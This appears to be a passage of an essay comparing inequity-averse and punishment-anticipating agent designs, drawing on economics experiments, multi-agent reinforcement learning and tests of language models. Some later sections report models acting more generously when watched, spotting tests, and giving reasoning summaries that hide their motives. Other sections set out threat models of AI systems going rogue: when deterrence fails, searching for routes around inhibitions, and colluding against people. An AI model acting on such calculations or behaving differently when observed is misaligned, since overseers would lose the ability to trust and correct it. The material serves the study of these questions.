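The main argument for this design is that it penalizes the agent early. A selfish agent in a fishery has to work out that today's large catch caused a poor season much later, after many other events and other agents' choices. Machine learning researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. An inequity-averse agent loses reward as soon as it gets more than the others, so it can learn restraint without connecting its catch to the poor season. Unlike an agent that anticipates punishment, it also doesn't need to predict how others will respond.

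A designer could instead reward every agent for the group's total. Hughes and colleagues reject this partly because an agent then gets credit for others' work, and partly because the total may be private in realistic settings. The privacy objection also applies to their own design, in which every agent sees every other agent's trace at each step. An agent that deals with people would have to estimate how much each person has gained.

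### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the design on groups of five agents in two simple video games. The agents learned by A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of an agent play separate games at once and pool what they learn. Each apple was worth 1 unit of reward. Each agent could also fine another with a beam, which reduced the firing agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

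In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows their growth, and above a certain level no apples grow. The game begins just past that level, so nobody earns anything until someone leaves the field to clean the river. Each agent would rather pick apples while others clean.

In Harvest, apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of producing an apple if at least three apples are close by, a 0.5 per cent chance if there is only one, and no chance if there are none. An agent that strips a patch gains immediately, but the patch then stays barren for the rest of the 1,000-step game.

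Selfish A3C agents failed to cooperate in either game, even though they had the fining beam. The guilt term solved this problem in Cleanup. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group earned far more. Cleaning directly reduces guilt because it grows apples for the agents who are behind. Envy did not help, since fining an agent for picking apples does little to make cleaning more attractive.

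The results in Harvest were almost the reverse. Guilt produced only a small improvement when all five agents had it, perhaps because an agent's lead changes quickly with the positions of the apples and is a poor indicator of whether it is overharvesting. Envy worked much better, and a single envious agent was enough to sustain the apples. With an α of 5 and four other players, an agent loses 12.5 units of reward at every step that one neighbour's trace is 10 ahead of its own. Fining that neighbour reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit and removes the gap immediately. The envious agent therefore has a strong incentive to fine whoever is taking the most, and the others learn to take less.

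Fines consumed a very large part of what this cooperating group collected. Its cooperation is also partly evidence for the rival design. The other four agents in the group with one envious member had no fairness term, and seem to have held back because overharvesting brought fines. They were punishment-anticipating agents in the sense used here, and they behaved well because one member was willing to give up reward to punish them.

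To test whether timing mattered, Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic signal. The benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. This is good evidence for the early-warning argument, because the delayed agents still received the penalties, but too late to associate them with their actions.

Another set of games resembled dictator experiments. Two agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, all the apples began in the left room, and the left agent could send any it had not yet eaten to the right. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button and learned not to. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although this could only reduce their own supply. They also pressed a button that gave the other agent extra apples without reducing their own supply.

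In the last of these games, the right agent had half as many apples as the left one and could press a button that removed the left agent's remaining apples. The right agent gained no apples by pressing it, but envious agents pressed it anyway. An envious agent's reward improves when the gap between it and a better-off player narrows, whether it gains or the other player loses, so destroying the other player's payoff becomes worthwhile. For an agent that deals with people, this is a reason to keep β and set α to zero, but the agent would then lose the ability to police others that made envy useful in Harvest.

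Hughes and colleagues also note that guilty agents are easy to exploit, which is why guilt worked only in a whole group of guilty agents.

### Later reward designs

One later comparison casts doubt on how general the improvement is. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) tested guilty agents with a β of 0.05 in open-source versions of both games. They collected less than selfish agents in both Cleanup (432 units against 484) and Harvest (495 against 622).

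The Harvest result is not very surprising, since guilt had helped little there in 2018. The Cleanup result conflicts more directly with the original finding. However, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi used a different learning algorithm in that game, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and did not tune its settings. Their selfish agents may have been better learners. If guilt helps mainly by making up for poor credit assignment, an agent that already connects its actions to distant consequences has less to gain from it.

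Their own explanation is that plain inequity aversion compares only what agents earn. An agent that cleans the river and one that idles in the field may have equally few apples, and a guilty agent treats them alike. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi had each agent estimate how much every other agent had changed its surroundings, and scale that agent's reward by the estimate before comparing it with its own. Their agents collected 663 units in Cleanup and 686 in Harvest. But the scaling makes agents that have had little effect look poorer than they are. An agent that is ahead therefore loses more reward over an idler than over a cleaner with equally few apples, which is the reverse of what anyone who thinks rewards should reflect effort would want.

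Researchers have also tried to estimate the size of the guilt term from human data. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and who regularly rated their happiness. They estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They used the estimate, 1.118, as the weight of a guilt penalty for two artificial agents. The penalty applied when an agent chose the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average. It represents guilt about causing a loss, whereas the Fehr–Schmidt guilt term applies whenever an agent is ahead of its partner, whatever the cause.

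Agents with the human-derived weight chose the safe payment 45.9 per cent of the time, close to the 48.4 per cent figure for people choosing for themselves and a partner. Selfish agents chose it 10.1 per cent of the time, agents with a weight of 0.5 chose it 15.0 per cent of the time, and agents with a weight of 1 chose it 39.8 per cent of the time. Of the four groups, the agents with the human-derived weight had the smallest difference between their rewards, but they also had the lowest total reward.

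The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard error of the estimated weight is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt. The estimate is also in points on a happiness scale, while the agents' penalty is in units of lost payoff, and the method doesn't establish that one point equals one unit. Mehta and Shah trained each kind of agent only once. Their experiment does show that behaviour can change sharply with the size of the penalty, with a jump from 15 to nearly 40 per cent between weights of 0.5 and 1.

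*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) extended the ultimatum game experiments in *Decoding fairness*, in which self-interested learners usually settled on equal splits. Each player kept two running estimates for every action, one of its future payoff and one of its future fairness reward. Players received the fairness reward whenever both ended a round with the same amount. A weight ω between 0 and 1 determined how much the fairness estimate counted. Offers could again be 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the sum.

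Without a fairness reward, proposers offered half about 85 per cent of the time, and this increased to nearly 100 per cent as ω rose. At low weights, most responders demanded at least half. At middling weights, most became willing to accept 30 per cent, and at higher weights they went back to demanding half.

The rewards from a single round explain much of this. Rejecting an offer earns the fairness reward because it leaves both players equal, with nothing. With a fairness reward of 0.2 and ω at 0.5, accepting an offer of 0.3 is worth 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, while rejecting it is worth 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. At an ω of 0.8, accepting is worth 0.06 and rejecting 0.16. A responder with a moderate fairness motive can accept an occasional low offer, since a proposer with the same motive rarely makes one. When ω approaches 1, responders become indifferent between accepting half and refusing it, because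 both choices leave the players equal. Such an agent is perfectly fair but has no reason to prefer a deal to no deal, so its own payoff has to keep a substantial weight in the reward.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the proposer's fairness objective and let it see only its own previous offer. When the responder's fairness weight was low, both players settled on the unfair split. As the weight rose, the selfish proposer learned to offer half. This result may be the best argument for building a fairness motive into at least some agents. An agent that anticipates punishment is fair because someone else is willing to give up money to punish unfairness, and a population made up entirely of such agents may contain nobody willing to do that. People can punish an agent that deals with them unfairly, but when two artificial agents bargain with each other on people's behalf, there may be nobody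 to do so.

### Does the function describe people?

The Fehr–Schmidt function is appealing partly because it is meant to summarize how people actually weigh fairness. In what they called a rather crude first test, Fehr and Schmidt in 1999 chose a distribution of types that was consistent with ultimatum game results and asked whether it could also account for other games. They assumed that 30 per cent of people have no envy or guilt, 30 per cent have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, 30 per cent have an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, and 10 per cent have an α of 4 and a β of 0.6. This distribution implies that fewer than 3 per cent of groups could sustain cooperation in a typical four-person public goods game without punishment. Across the experiments they collected, 73 per cent of participants contributed nothing in the final round, which is roughly in line with the model but leaves a good deal of giving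 unexplained.

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion as a case study to argue that experimental economists should raise their standards. Shaked had already objected, in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006), that a theory with so many free parameters can predict anything from competition to cooperation. Binmore and Shaked added that the ultimatum data are consistent with more than one distribution of types, and that Fehr and Schmidt had used a different distribution in three later papers on employment contracts. They also argued that pure self-interest explains behaviour in several of the games equally well. They preferred to explain behaviour by the social norms that people bring into the laboratory.

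Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to have found a unique distribution. The later papers reduced four types to two because the contract games were too laborious to solve otherwise, and in both versions 60 per cent of people have a β below one half. They pointed out that some of the model's predictions, such as the result for competing proposers, hold for any distribution, whereas an appeal to unspecified norms can fit any outcome after the fact. They also conceded that the model is incomplete, since it leaves out, for example, people's responses to intentions and some people's wish to increase the group's total.

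In one of the contract games, the model predicted that workers' effort would average 5.4, and it averaged 5.2. It predicted an average voluntary bonus of 6.2, but employers paid an average of 10.4, about two-thirds more.

The exchange ended in disagreement. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) called Binmore and Shaked's critique deeply flawed. Binmore and Shaked answered in a rejoinder, also published as *Experimental Economics*, that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims. They repeated that about 90 per cent of experienced players defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with slightly under half of beginners.

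The critics seem right that a distribution chosen to fit one game, and only roughly compared with results from other games, is weak evidence that people have these preferences. But the criticism doesn't affect the thresholds, which follow from the function whether or not anyone has it. A designer can give an agent these preferences by choosing α and β. The dispute matters if the designer wants the agent to treat people as another person would, or wants to copy α and β from measurements of people.

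Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006) tested the second idea in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* by having the same people play four games. To measure guilt, represented by β, they asked participants to choose between taking $20 and leaving another person with nothing, or having each person receive *x* dollars. Someone who is indifferent between the two options has a β of 1 − *x*/20. The average participant switched to the equal payment at about $11, which implies a β of 0.45. About 43 per cent switched at $9 or less, which implies a β above one half. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed a similar share, 40 per cent.

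For the 61 participants whose answers were consistent enough to use, the model predicted the group's overall behaviour fairly well. It often failed for individuals, whose envy and guilt in two of the games were very poor predictors of what they did in the others. If a designer measured one person's β in a dictator game and gave it to an agent acting for that person, the agent might therefore behave quite unlike them in a public goods game.

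## What happens when punishment becomes impossible

When the other side can refuse, a selfish agent that anticipates punishment may make the same offer as an inequity-averse agent. If the other side can't refuse, the selfish agent offers 0, while an inequity-averse agent with a constant guilt parameter β above one half still gives half, and agent B still gives 4. An agent with weaker guilt may also give nothing, so removing the power to refuse can fail to reveal its guilt.

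### Weak vetoes

Often punishment becomes less likely without disappearing, as when a customer can complain to a regulator that investigates only some complaints. Suppose that a refusal takes effect with probability *v*, and that otherwise the agent's split goes through anyway. The agent's expected payoff is then

(10 − *x*) · (1 − *v*(1 − *p*(*x*))),

where *p*(*x*) is again the probability that the responder accepts. Take the acceptance probabilities from the earlier worked example, and assume that everyone refuses an offer of 0. The agent offers 4 if refusals take effect more than about 54 per cent of the time and 3 if they do so between 40 and 54 per cent of the time. Below 40 per cent it offers nothing, because small offers win over too few responders to be worth making. Someone who watched this agent while the veto was slowly weakening would see its offer slip from 4 to 3, and then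 drop straight to 0.

An inequity-averse agent may also offer less once responders lose their veto. Facing the same responders, agent B expects a reward of 5.00 from offering half and 4.95 from offering 4, so it offers half. Without the veto, it goes back to offering 4. A modest fall in offers therefore does not rule out a real fairness motive.

The two designs also differ in how much they would sacrifice to abolish the veto. Agent A expects 5.40 units with the veto and 10 without it, so it would sacrifice up to 4.60. Agent B would sacrifice up to 0.50. An agent with a constant β of 0.6 gives half with or without the veto and would sacrifice nothing. A designer who relies on anticipated punishment therefore has to protect the means of punishment from the agent.

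### People without a threat over them

Forsythe and colleagues found in 1994 that dictators gave significantly less than proposers, but this did not rule out the possibility that participants may behave well because the experimenter is watching. Bolton and Zwick tested this explanation in 1995. In one version of their game, they hid individual choices from the experimenter. In another, a responder who refused lost their own share but could not reduce the proposer's. Hiding the choices made fairly little difference, whereas proposers took the larger share almost every time when a refusal could not reduce their own.

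Proposers who know the smallest offer a responder will accept can offer exactly that much without being punished. *Fear of rejection or concern for fairness* found that most offer little more. The paper also suggests that fear of rejection is more prominent in people who score highly on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others.

In Shor's (2009) *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, students offered an average of $3.90 out of $10 when the recipient could veto the offer and $2.66 when the recipient could not. Online participants offered $4.61 and $2.87. Other proposers could first choose whether the recipient would have a veto, and 33 of 54 online proposers and 26 of 52 students kept it. Neither design predicts this choice, because a selfish proposer should remove the veto, and so should a proposer who has a fair division in mind, since they can simply carry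 it out without the recipient's approval.

Proposers who let responders keep the power to refuse offered about half, which responders rarely reject, so the choice probably cost them little. Shor therefore varied the alternative to the ultimatum game, with 20 online proposers in each version. When the alternative was to keep the whole $10, 11 chose the game. When it was a guaranteed $5 each, eight chose the game, and four of those offered exactly $5, risking a refusal with no chance of earning more. When it was $8 each, $3 more than an even split of the $10, only two chose the game. People seem to value giving others a say, but few seem willing to give up $3 to do so.

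In a further version, a proposer who declined to play kept the $10, and the experimenters never recruited a recipient. Still, 56 per cent chose to play. A guilt term cannot explain this, because it compares the agent's payoff with those of other players, and a proposer who declined would have had no other player. Shor concludes that people have an intrinsic wish to include others in decisions, though some may have played because they felt they had signed up for a game. If the wish is real, people differ from an inequity-averse agent, which cares about the final division and would be content to impose a fair one.

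### Three kinds of giver

An average dictator gift of about a quarter could mean that most people are somewhat fair, or that a few very fair people are mixed in with many selfish ones. To tell these apart, researchers have to observe the same person with and without the threat of punishment. Gianotti, Nash and colleagues (2018), in *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance*, did this with 184 people. Each divided 100 units, worth 3 Swiss francs, in four rounds where the recipient could punish and four where the recipient could not, with a new recipient every time. A recipient could spend up to 25 units on punishment, and each unit spent cost the giver 5. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups people by how similarly they behaved, and found three groups.

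| Group | People | Gift under threat | Gift without threat | Earnings (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary compliers | 25 (13.6%) | 45.40 | 29.80 | 18.82 |
| Sanction-based compliers | 105 (57.1%) | 43.24 | 2.40 | 22.20 |
| Non-compliers | 54 (29.3%) | 21.48 | 4.21 | 18.58 |

Voluntary and sanction-based compliers gave almost the same amount when they could be punished. When punishment was impossible, the voluntary compliers gave about a third less, but still twelve times as much as the sanction-based compliers, who behaved very much like punishment-anticipating agents.

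The sanction-based compliers earned the most, as a defender of the punishment-anticipating design would expect. They finished 3.38 francs ahead of the voluntary compliers. Nearly all of that gap came from the rounds without a threat of punishment, in which the voluntary compliers gave away about 110 more units, worth 3.29 francs. An inequity-averse agent would likewise give up earnings to be fair whenever it had power over someone who could not retaliate.

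The non-compliers were selfish but earned significantly less than the sanction-based compliers. They gave more under threat than without it, but too little to satisfy recipients. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain suggest a reason. Sanction-based compliers showed more resting activity than non-compliers in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control, and a stronger brain response in a task that required them to hold back a button press. Voluntary compliers stood out for activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, which researchers associate with understanding other people's minds. These analyses were exploratory, and the correlation between activity in that region and unthreatened giving was weak. Still, the earnings alone show that wanting to avoid punishment isn't enough; a punishment-anticipating agent also has to predict punishment well and act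 on the prediction.

Earlier studies had usually measured only how much a threat changed each person's gift. The change was about 41 units for the sanction-based compliers, 17 for the non-compliers and 16 for the voluntary compliers. This measure therefore groups the fairest people with the most selfish, because neither group's gifts change much. Anyone testing an artificial agent has the same problem. If the agent's behaviour stays the same when the threat disappears, the tester still has to check whether it was behaving well to begin with.

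The proportions in the table may not hold elsewhere. Across all 184 people, the average gift fell from about 37 units to 7, so people gave less than a fifth as much without the threat of punishment. The meta-analysis of ultimatum and dictator games implied that about 60 per cent or more of the giving remains. Perhaps people who played both versions side by side took the rounds without the threat as permission to keep the money.

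### The last round in language models

Players also can't be punished for what they do in the last round of a game, and Affonso told the models at the start that they would play ten rounds. The figures below give the percentage of games in which each model cooperated, pooled across ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
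| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |

People in comparable experiments typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds, so some of the models cooperated much more often than people do and others less often.

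Gemini 3 Pro played much as a punishment-anticipating agent should. Suppose its partner plays tit for tat, copying whatever it did in the previous round, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30. Defecting only in the last round earns 9 × 3 + 5, or 32, while defecting in the last two earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1, or 30. A selfish player's best plan is therefore to cooperate nine times and then defect. Backward induction leads to defecting from the start only if the partner is also assumed to reason selfishly.

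The simplest reading of Claude Opus 4.6's 56.9 per cent cooperation rate in round ten is that it kept reciprocating as it had in earlier rounds, not that it was undecided. It cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and only 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected. The same rule would produce a rate of 56.9 per cent in the last round if about 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round nine.

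An inequity-averse agent with a β above 0.4 would do the same in this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a partner it expects to cooperate and defecting against a defector. So would a model that had only learned a habit of reciprocating. Affonso leans towards the view that Anthropic's frontier models value cooperation for its own sake, partly because their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round. The Gemini 3 models write about trust and reputation until round nine and about defection in round ten. The wording fits the behaviour in both cases, but it is weaker evidence than the choices because a model can write about fairness without being motivated by it.

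The larger contrasts in these results are hard to attribute to chance. Although the frontier models played each fixed strategy only once in each game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the final round of 41 of its 72 games, and Gemini 3 Pro in none of its 61. Small differences, such as the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, mean very little. The frontier models also played with simple programs rather than people or other models, and Affonso did not test at scale whether a different cover story or goal would change the results. An agent told to maximize a company's profit might treat the last round differently.

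The results may not apply to the newer models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released. Even between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cooperation across all rounds fell from 56.2 to 35.7 per cent.

### Hidden and public choices

Strangers can also punish bad behaviour if they hear about it. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested whether language models cooperate more when future partners will learn what they did. They placed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 in a simulated economy. Each model earned credits by completing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for upkeep. If its balance fell below zero, the environment shut it down permanently. In each round, the model chose from a menu of options that set the work and pay for itself and another model.

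A generous choice is hard to interpret because it can have two sources. A model may value what happens to the other model, which Perrault and Wilder call other-regarding utility. Or its generosity may be instrumental, because it expects a later benefit such as a returned favour or progress on a shared goal. If a model gives up 10 credits so that another can have 20, either could be the reason. Perrault and Wilder propose four ways to tell them apart, each of which depends on an assumption about what the experiment changes.

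One test is to change only the later benefits. If the other model stays the same but future partners will now see the choice, concern for the other model should also stay the same, so any change in behaviour points to instrumental reasoning. Another test is to make the gift something with little use beyond the moment, such as pleasant work. The models gave up some credits to work on the kinds of task they preferred, and giving another model such work in a single encounter is unlikely to bring a return.

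The remaining two methods change the description of the other model. The first uses two descriptions that give the model no instrumental reason to treat the other model differently. If it does so anyway, it must care more about the other model under one description than under the other. If it treats them alike, the result is inconclusive because it may care about both equally. The second method uses descriptions that should make cooperation more or less profitable. A model that ignores the change is probably not acting for profit. If it responds, the reason is unclear because its concern for the other model may also have changed.

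When its choices were hidden from the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol valued that model's credits as highly as its own only if the other model was a copy of itself or had similar goals. When its choices were public, it gave more weight to the other model's credits and more often gave up its preferred tasks. GLM 5.3 also shared more credits and more of the preferred tasks when its choices were public, mainly with models it had less in common with. Judged by the first method, some of this generosity was instrumental. But making their choices public hardly affected whether either model would let the model it was dealing with be shut down.

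GPT-5.6 Sol also drew a distinction that is hard to explain by self-interest. Perrault and Wilder sometimes described the other model as Sol's "continuation" and sometimes as a "fork". With only that word changed, Sol was usually willing to be shut down so that its continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never so that a fork could. The two were equally useful to Sol, so by the third method this suggests concern for the continuation itself.

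Claude Fable 5.1 was already very cooperative when its choices were hidden, and it hardly changed when they became public. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own, nearly always accepted less attractive work to improve theirs, and let itself be shut down to keep them running. The main exception was that it was more willing to let a model be shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games. Because Fable cooperated at a high level in both settings, it resembles the voluntary compliers in the Swiss experiment rather than the non-compliers. Perrault and Wilder conclude that most of its cooperation was not instrumental.

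Fable acted more as if it wanted to maximize the total, whoever received it, than like an inequity-averse agent. An agent that accepts its own shutdown so that a richer partner can become richer widens the gap between them. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, it would lose reward both from its own loss and from envy. Removing the incentive to cooperate can show that some other motive is at work, but further tests have to establish which one. Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents, which sent apples to another room at a loss to themselves, are easier to interpret because the designers wrote the motive into the reward.

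When Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times and score each model by its average credits, Fable began to favour its own copies over other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative and mostly pursued their own immediate credits. So even Fable's generosity depended partly on how it understood the task. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' dispositions in this area are not very stable, and present their results mainly as a demonstration of the method.

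### Stated reasons

A simpler method would be to check whether a model's reasoning mentions reputation. Perrault and Wilder tested how well this works by having GPT-5.6 Sol label the models' reasoning and stated rationales. They reviewed 50 examples and agreed with 90 per cent of the labels. They then measured how much of each change in behaviour came from responses that gave the relevant motive. Suppose publicity raises the rate of sharing from 40 to 60 per cent. If responses that mention reputation account for 15 of those 20 points, a reader of the reasoning could have detected three-quarters of the effect.

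For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning was available, most of the change usually appeared in responses that named the motive. There were exceptions, such as when it dealt with the model that played video games and its choices about tasks changed without a clear explanation in its reasoning. For the other two models, only summaries of the reasoning were available. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries understated several of the changes in its behaviour or left them out almost entirely. Fable's summaries were more informative but also missed some. An overseer who had only Sol's summaries and relied on them would therefore have underestimated how much its generosity depended on being seen, even if its full reasoning gave the reasons more accurately.

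Perrault and Wilder hid choices from the other model but could still see them themselves. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore expect its developer to read the results and retrain it, which is also a form of punishment. In the hidden setting, GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19 per cent of its responses, Fable in 4 per cent, and Sol in almost none. These figures probably understate how often the models recognized a test, because even when the prompt told them they were being evaluated, GLM mentioned it in only 46 per cent of responses and Fable in 29 per cent. Bolton and Zwick could hide people's choices from the experimenter, but those who test a model have to see its choices to learn anything. They could still try to make the model believe that nobody is watching.

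### When AI systems outgrow the threat

Experimenters remove punishment deliberately, but it could also disappear because an AI system becomes so capable that people can no longer detect what it does, or no longer stop it. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses systems that "go rogue", meaning that they seek power in ways their developers did not intend. In his account, such a system compares its best rogue option with its best alternative, and four things affect its choice: how satisfied it is with the alternative, how much it wants the power (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (inhibition), and how much it dislikes trying and failing (failure aversion).

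A punishment-anticipating agent has failure aversion but no inhibition. Let *G* be what it gains over its best alternative if the attempt succeeds, *F* what it loses if the attempt fails, and *s* the probability of success. It holds back only if

(1 − *s*) · *F* ≥ *s* · *G*, or *F*/*G* ≥ *s*/(1 − *s*).

When success is as likely as failure, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain to deter the agent. It has to be nine times as large when the chance of success is 90 per cent, 99 times at 99 per cent, and 999 times at 99.9 per cent. No society can keep increasing its penalties at that rate. Carlsmith similarly argues that a system that can take over very easily hardly needs to consider the cost of failing. But an agent that dislikes the necessary steps by more than *G* will refuse to take them however likely it is to succeed, so inhibition can still work when punishment can't.

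But a capable system may also get around its inhibitions. It can search the many possible routes to power for one that involves nothing it objects to, so an agent that refuses to lie might find a plan that requires no lies. Carlsmith does not think a single system is bound to become so dominant. He expects other AI systems to exist by then and thinks they might help people restrain it. But this protection fails if those systems join forces with the one they are supposed to restrain, or if each of them stops taking instructions from people.

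The guilt term in the inequity-averse design still applies when nobody can punish the agent, but it penalizes unequal outcomes, while an inhibition in Carlsmith's sense applies to actions. If an agent with a β of 0.6 could seize control of everything and then divide the proceeds equally, guilt would not stop it, and people would still have lost control. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that safety should rest largely on motives that make a system reject rogue actions as such, much as an honest person refuses to lie without calculating the results. Neither design has this kind of motive, and Carlsmith admits that relying on it in systems more capable than people would be extremely dangerous.

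Cooperation may remain profitable even for a powerful agent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) accepts that, without legal change, people and advanced AI systems may each do best by trying to disempower or destroy the other. It proposes giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People and AI systems could then trade in small, repeated transactions, and each side would have something to lose from conflict. The paper argues that in the long run trade creates immense value, while violence destroys it. Other AI systems that owned property would also have reason to defend the law against one that broke it. The paper does not present these rights as a complete solution.

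This is Hobbes's answer to the Foole with a legal system added, and it too works only as long as the stronger party needs the others. Suppose that an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 3 units a round by trading with people, which is worth 30 in total. If it seizes what they have, it gets 20 units now and then whatever it can produce alone. Seizing is worth 29, slightly less than trade, if the agent can produce 1 unit a round alone, but 30.8 if it can produce 1.2. Greater ability does not necessarily make seizing the better choice, because it may also raise the value of trade. But the agent will keep trading only while people can offer it something that it cannot get more easily without them.

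Two sides may fail to agree on peace even when both would gain from it. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of why states fight and argues that two of the usual causes are especially likely between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. The first is poor information, because the capabilities of such systems are hard to measure and their workings are hard to interpret. People might threaten a system already strong enough to ignore them, or a system might overestimate its chances and attack. The second is the difficulty of making binding promises. A law that protects an AI system's property deters the system from conflict only if it believes people will not repeal the law. People have just as much reason to doubt a system's promise to keep trading once it no longer needs them.

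## What happens when people, stakes or rules change

An agent may meet people who can still punish it but do so differently from the people it learned from. A punishment-anticipating agent then uses the wrong estimate of how likely they are to accept each offer. An inequity-averse agent depends less on that estimate, but it has to know what each side gains and what counts as a fair share, and it can be wrong about both.

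### The cost of a wrong acceptance curve

Suppose agent A learned to bargain with people who are more tolerant than those in the first example. The table shows what each offer would earn it on average with each group.

| Offer | Tolerant people who accept | Expected payoff, tolerant people | Expected payoff, strict people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3.60 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 80% | 6.40 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 87% | 6.09 | 4.55 |
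| 4 | 95% | 5.70 | 5.40 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Agent A learns to offer 2. If it keeps offering 2 when it meets the strict people, 65 per cent of its deals fail and it earns 2.80 units instead of a possible 5.40. The people also earn less, averaging 0.70 units each instead of 3.60.

An inequity-averse agent with a constant β of 0.6 offers half to everyone and earns 5 from both groups. A well-informed selfish agent would earn more from either group, but the inequity-averse agent needs no information about which group it is facing. Agent B, whose guilt grows with the square of the gap, would learn to offer the tolerant people 4. It would lose only 0.05 of its expected reward by making the same offer to the strict people, because guilt had already kept it away from low offers.

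A selfish agent can get some of this protection, but only if it knows that its predictions may be out of date. It loses 2.60 by offering 2 to strict people, but only 0.70 by offering 4 to tolerant people, so it should lean towards generosity when it is unsure which group it faces. Its best offer is 3 once it puts the chance of meeting strict people above about 15 per cent, and 4 above about 31 per cent.

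An agent that keeps learning can also correct itself. Agent A expects two refusals in ten and would get six or seven, so it should soon detect the change, although it would already have lost about 26 units by making ten offers of 2 instead of 4. Excessive generosity is much harder to detect. An agent that offers 4 to tolerant people sees 95 per cent of them accept instead of the expected 90 per cent, and it would need about 200 deals to be reasonably sure of the difference. Unless it tries lower offers, it may never find out that 2 would have earned more.

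### Do people judge a machine's offer differently?

According to Niszczota and Antoniou, Sanfey and colleagues found in 2003 that people reacted worse to low offers from humans than from computers. They suggested that a computer's low offer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. In *Money talks*, 28 participants rejected 34 per cent of proposals from humans and 18 per cent of those from computers. But *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* found almost no overall difference, with participants accepting 52 per cent of human offers and 53 per cent of computer offers.

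Studies with more capable machines disagree about whether people reject unfair offers more or less often from a machine than from a human. In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025), people played 21 rounds and rejected disadvantageous offers more often from an AI than from a human. A University College Dublin study, described in The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, found that people offered 10 cents out of a dollar were significantly more likely to accept when they thought they were dealing with an AI. The number of rounds might explain part of the conflict, since someone playing 21 rounds can refuse an early offer to try to get better ones later.

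The largest of these experiments found very little difference in the offers people would accept. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play several games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant. The smallest offer people would accept averaged 4.17 out of 10 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a human. On the steepest part of the strict people's curve, a shift of 0.05 lowers acceptance by about 1.5 percentage points, which would not change agent A's best offer. People's own offers changed more, from 4.81 when a person would respond to 4.53 when they knew ChatGPT would. When they could not tell which was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people. An agent that learned from people who did not know what it was may therefore get less cooperation once it has to identify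 itself.

It may also matter who gets the machine's money. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) found no significant difference between people's willingness to accept unfair offers from a human and from an AI agent that bargained for nobody. People were significantly more willing when the agent's earnings might go to another participant. But this doesn't reconcile all the results, because ChatGPT also acted for a real person in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, and people there were slightly more demanding. Since the evidence doesn't settle which way to adjust the human curve for machines, the agent needs data from people dealing with that kind of agent, under the conditions in which it will work.

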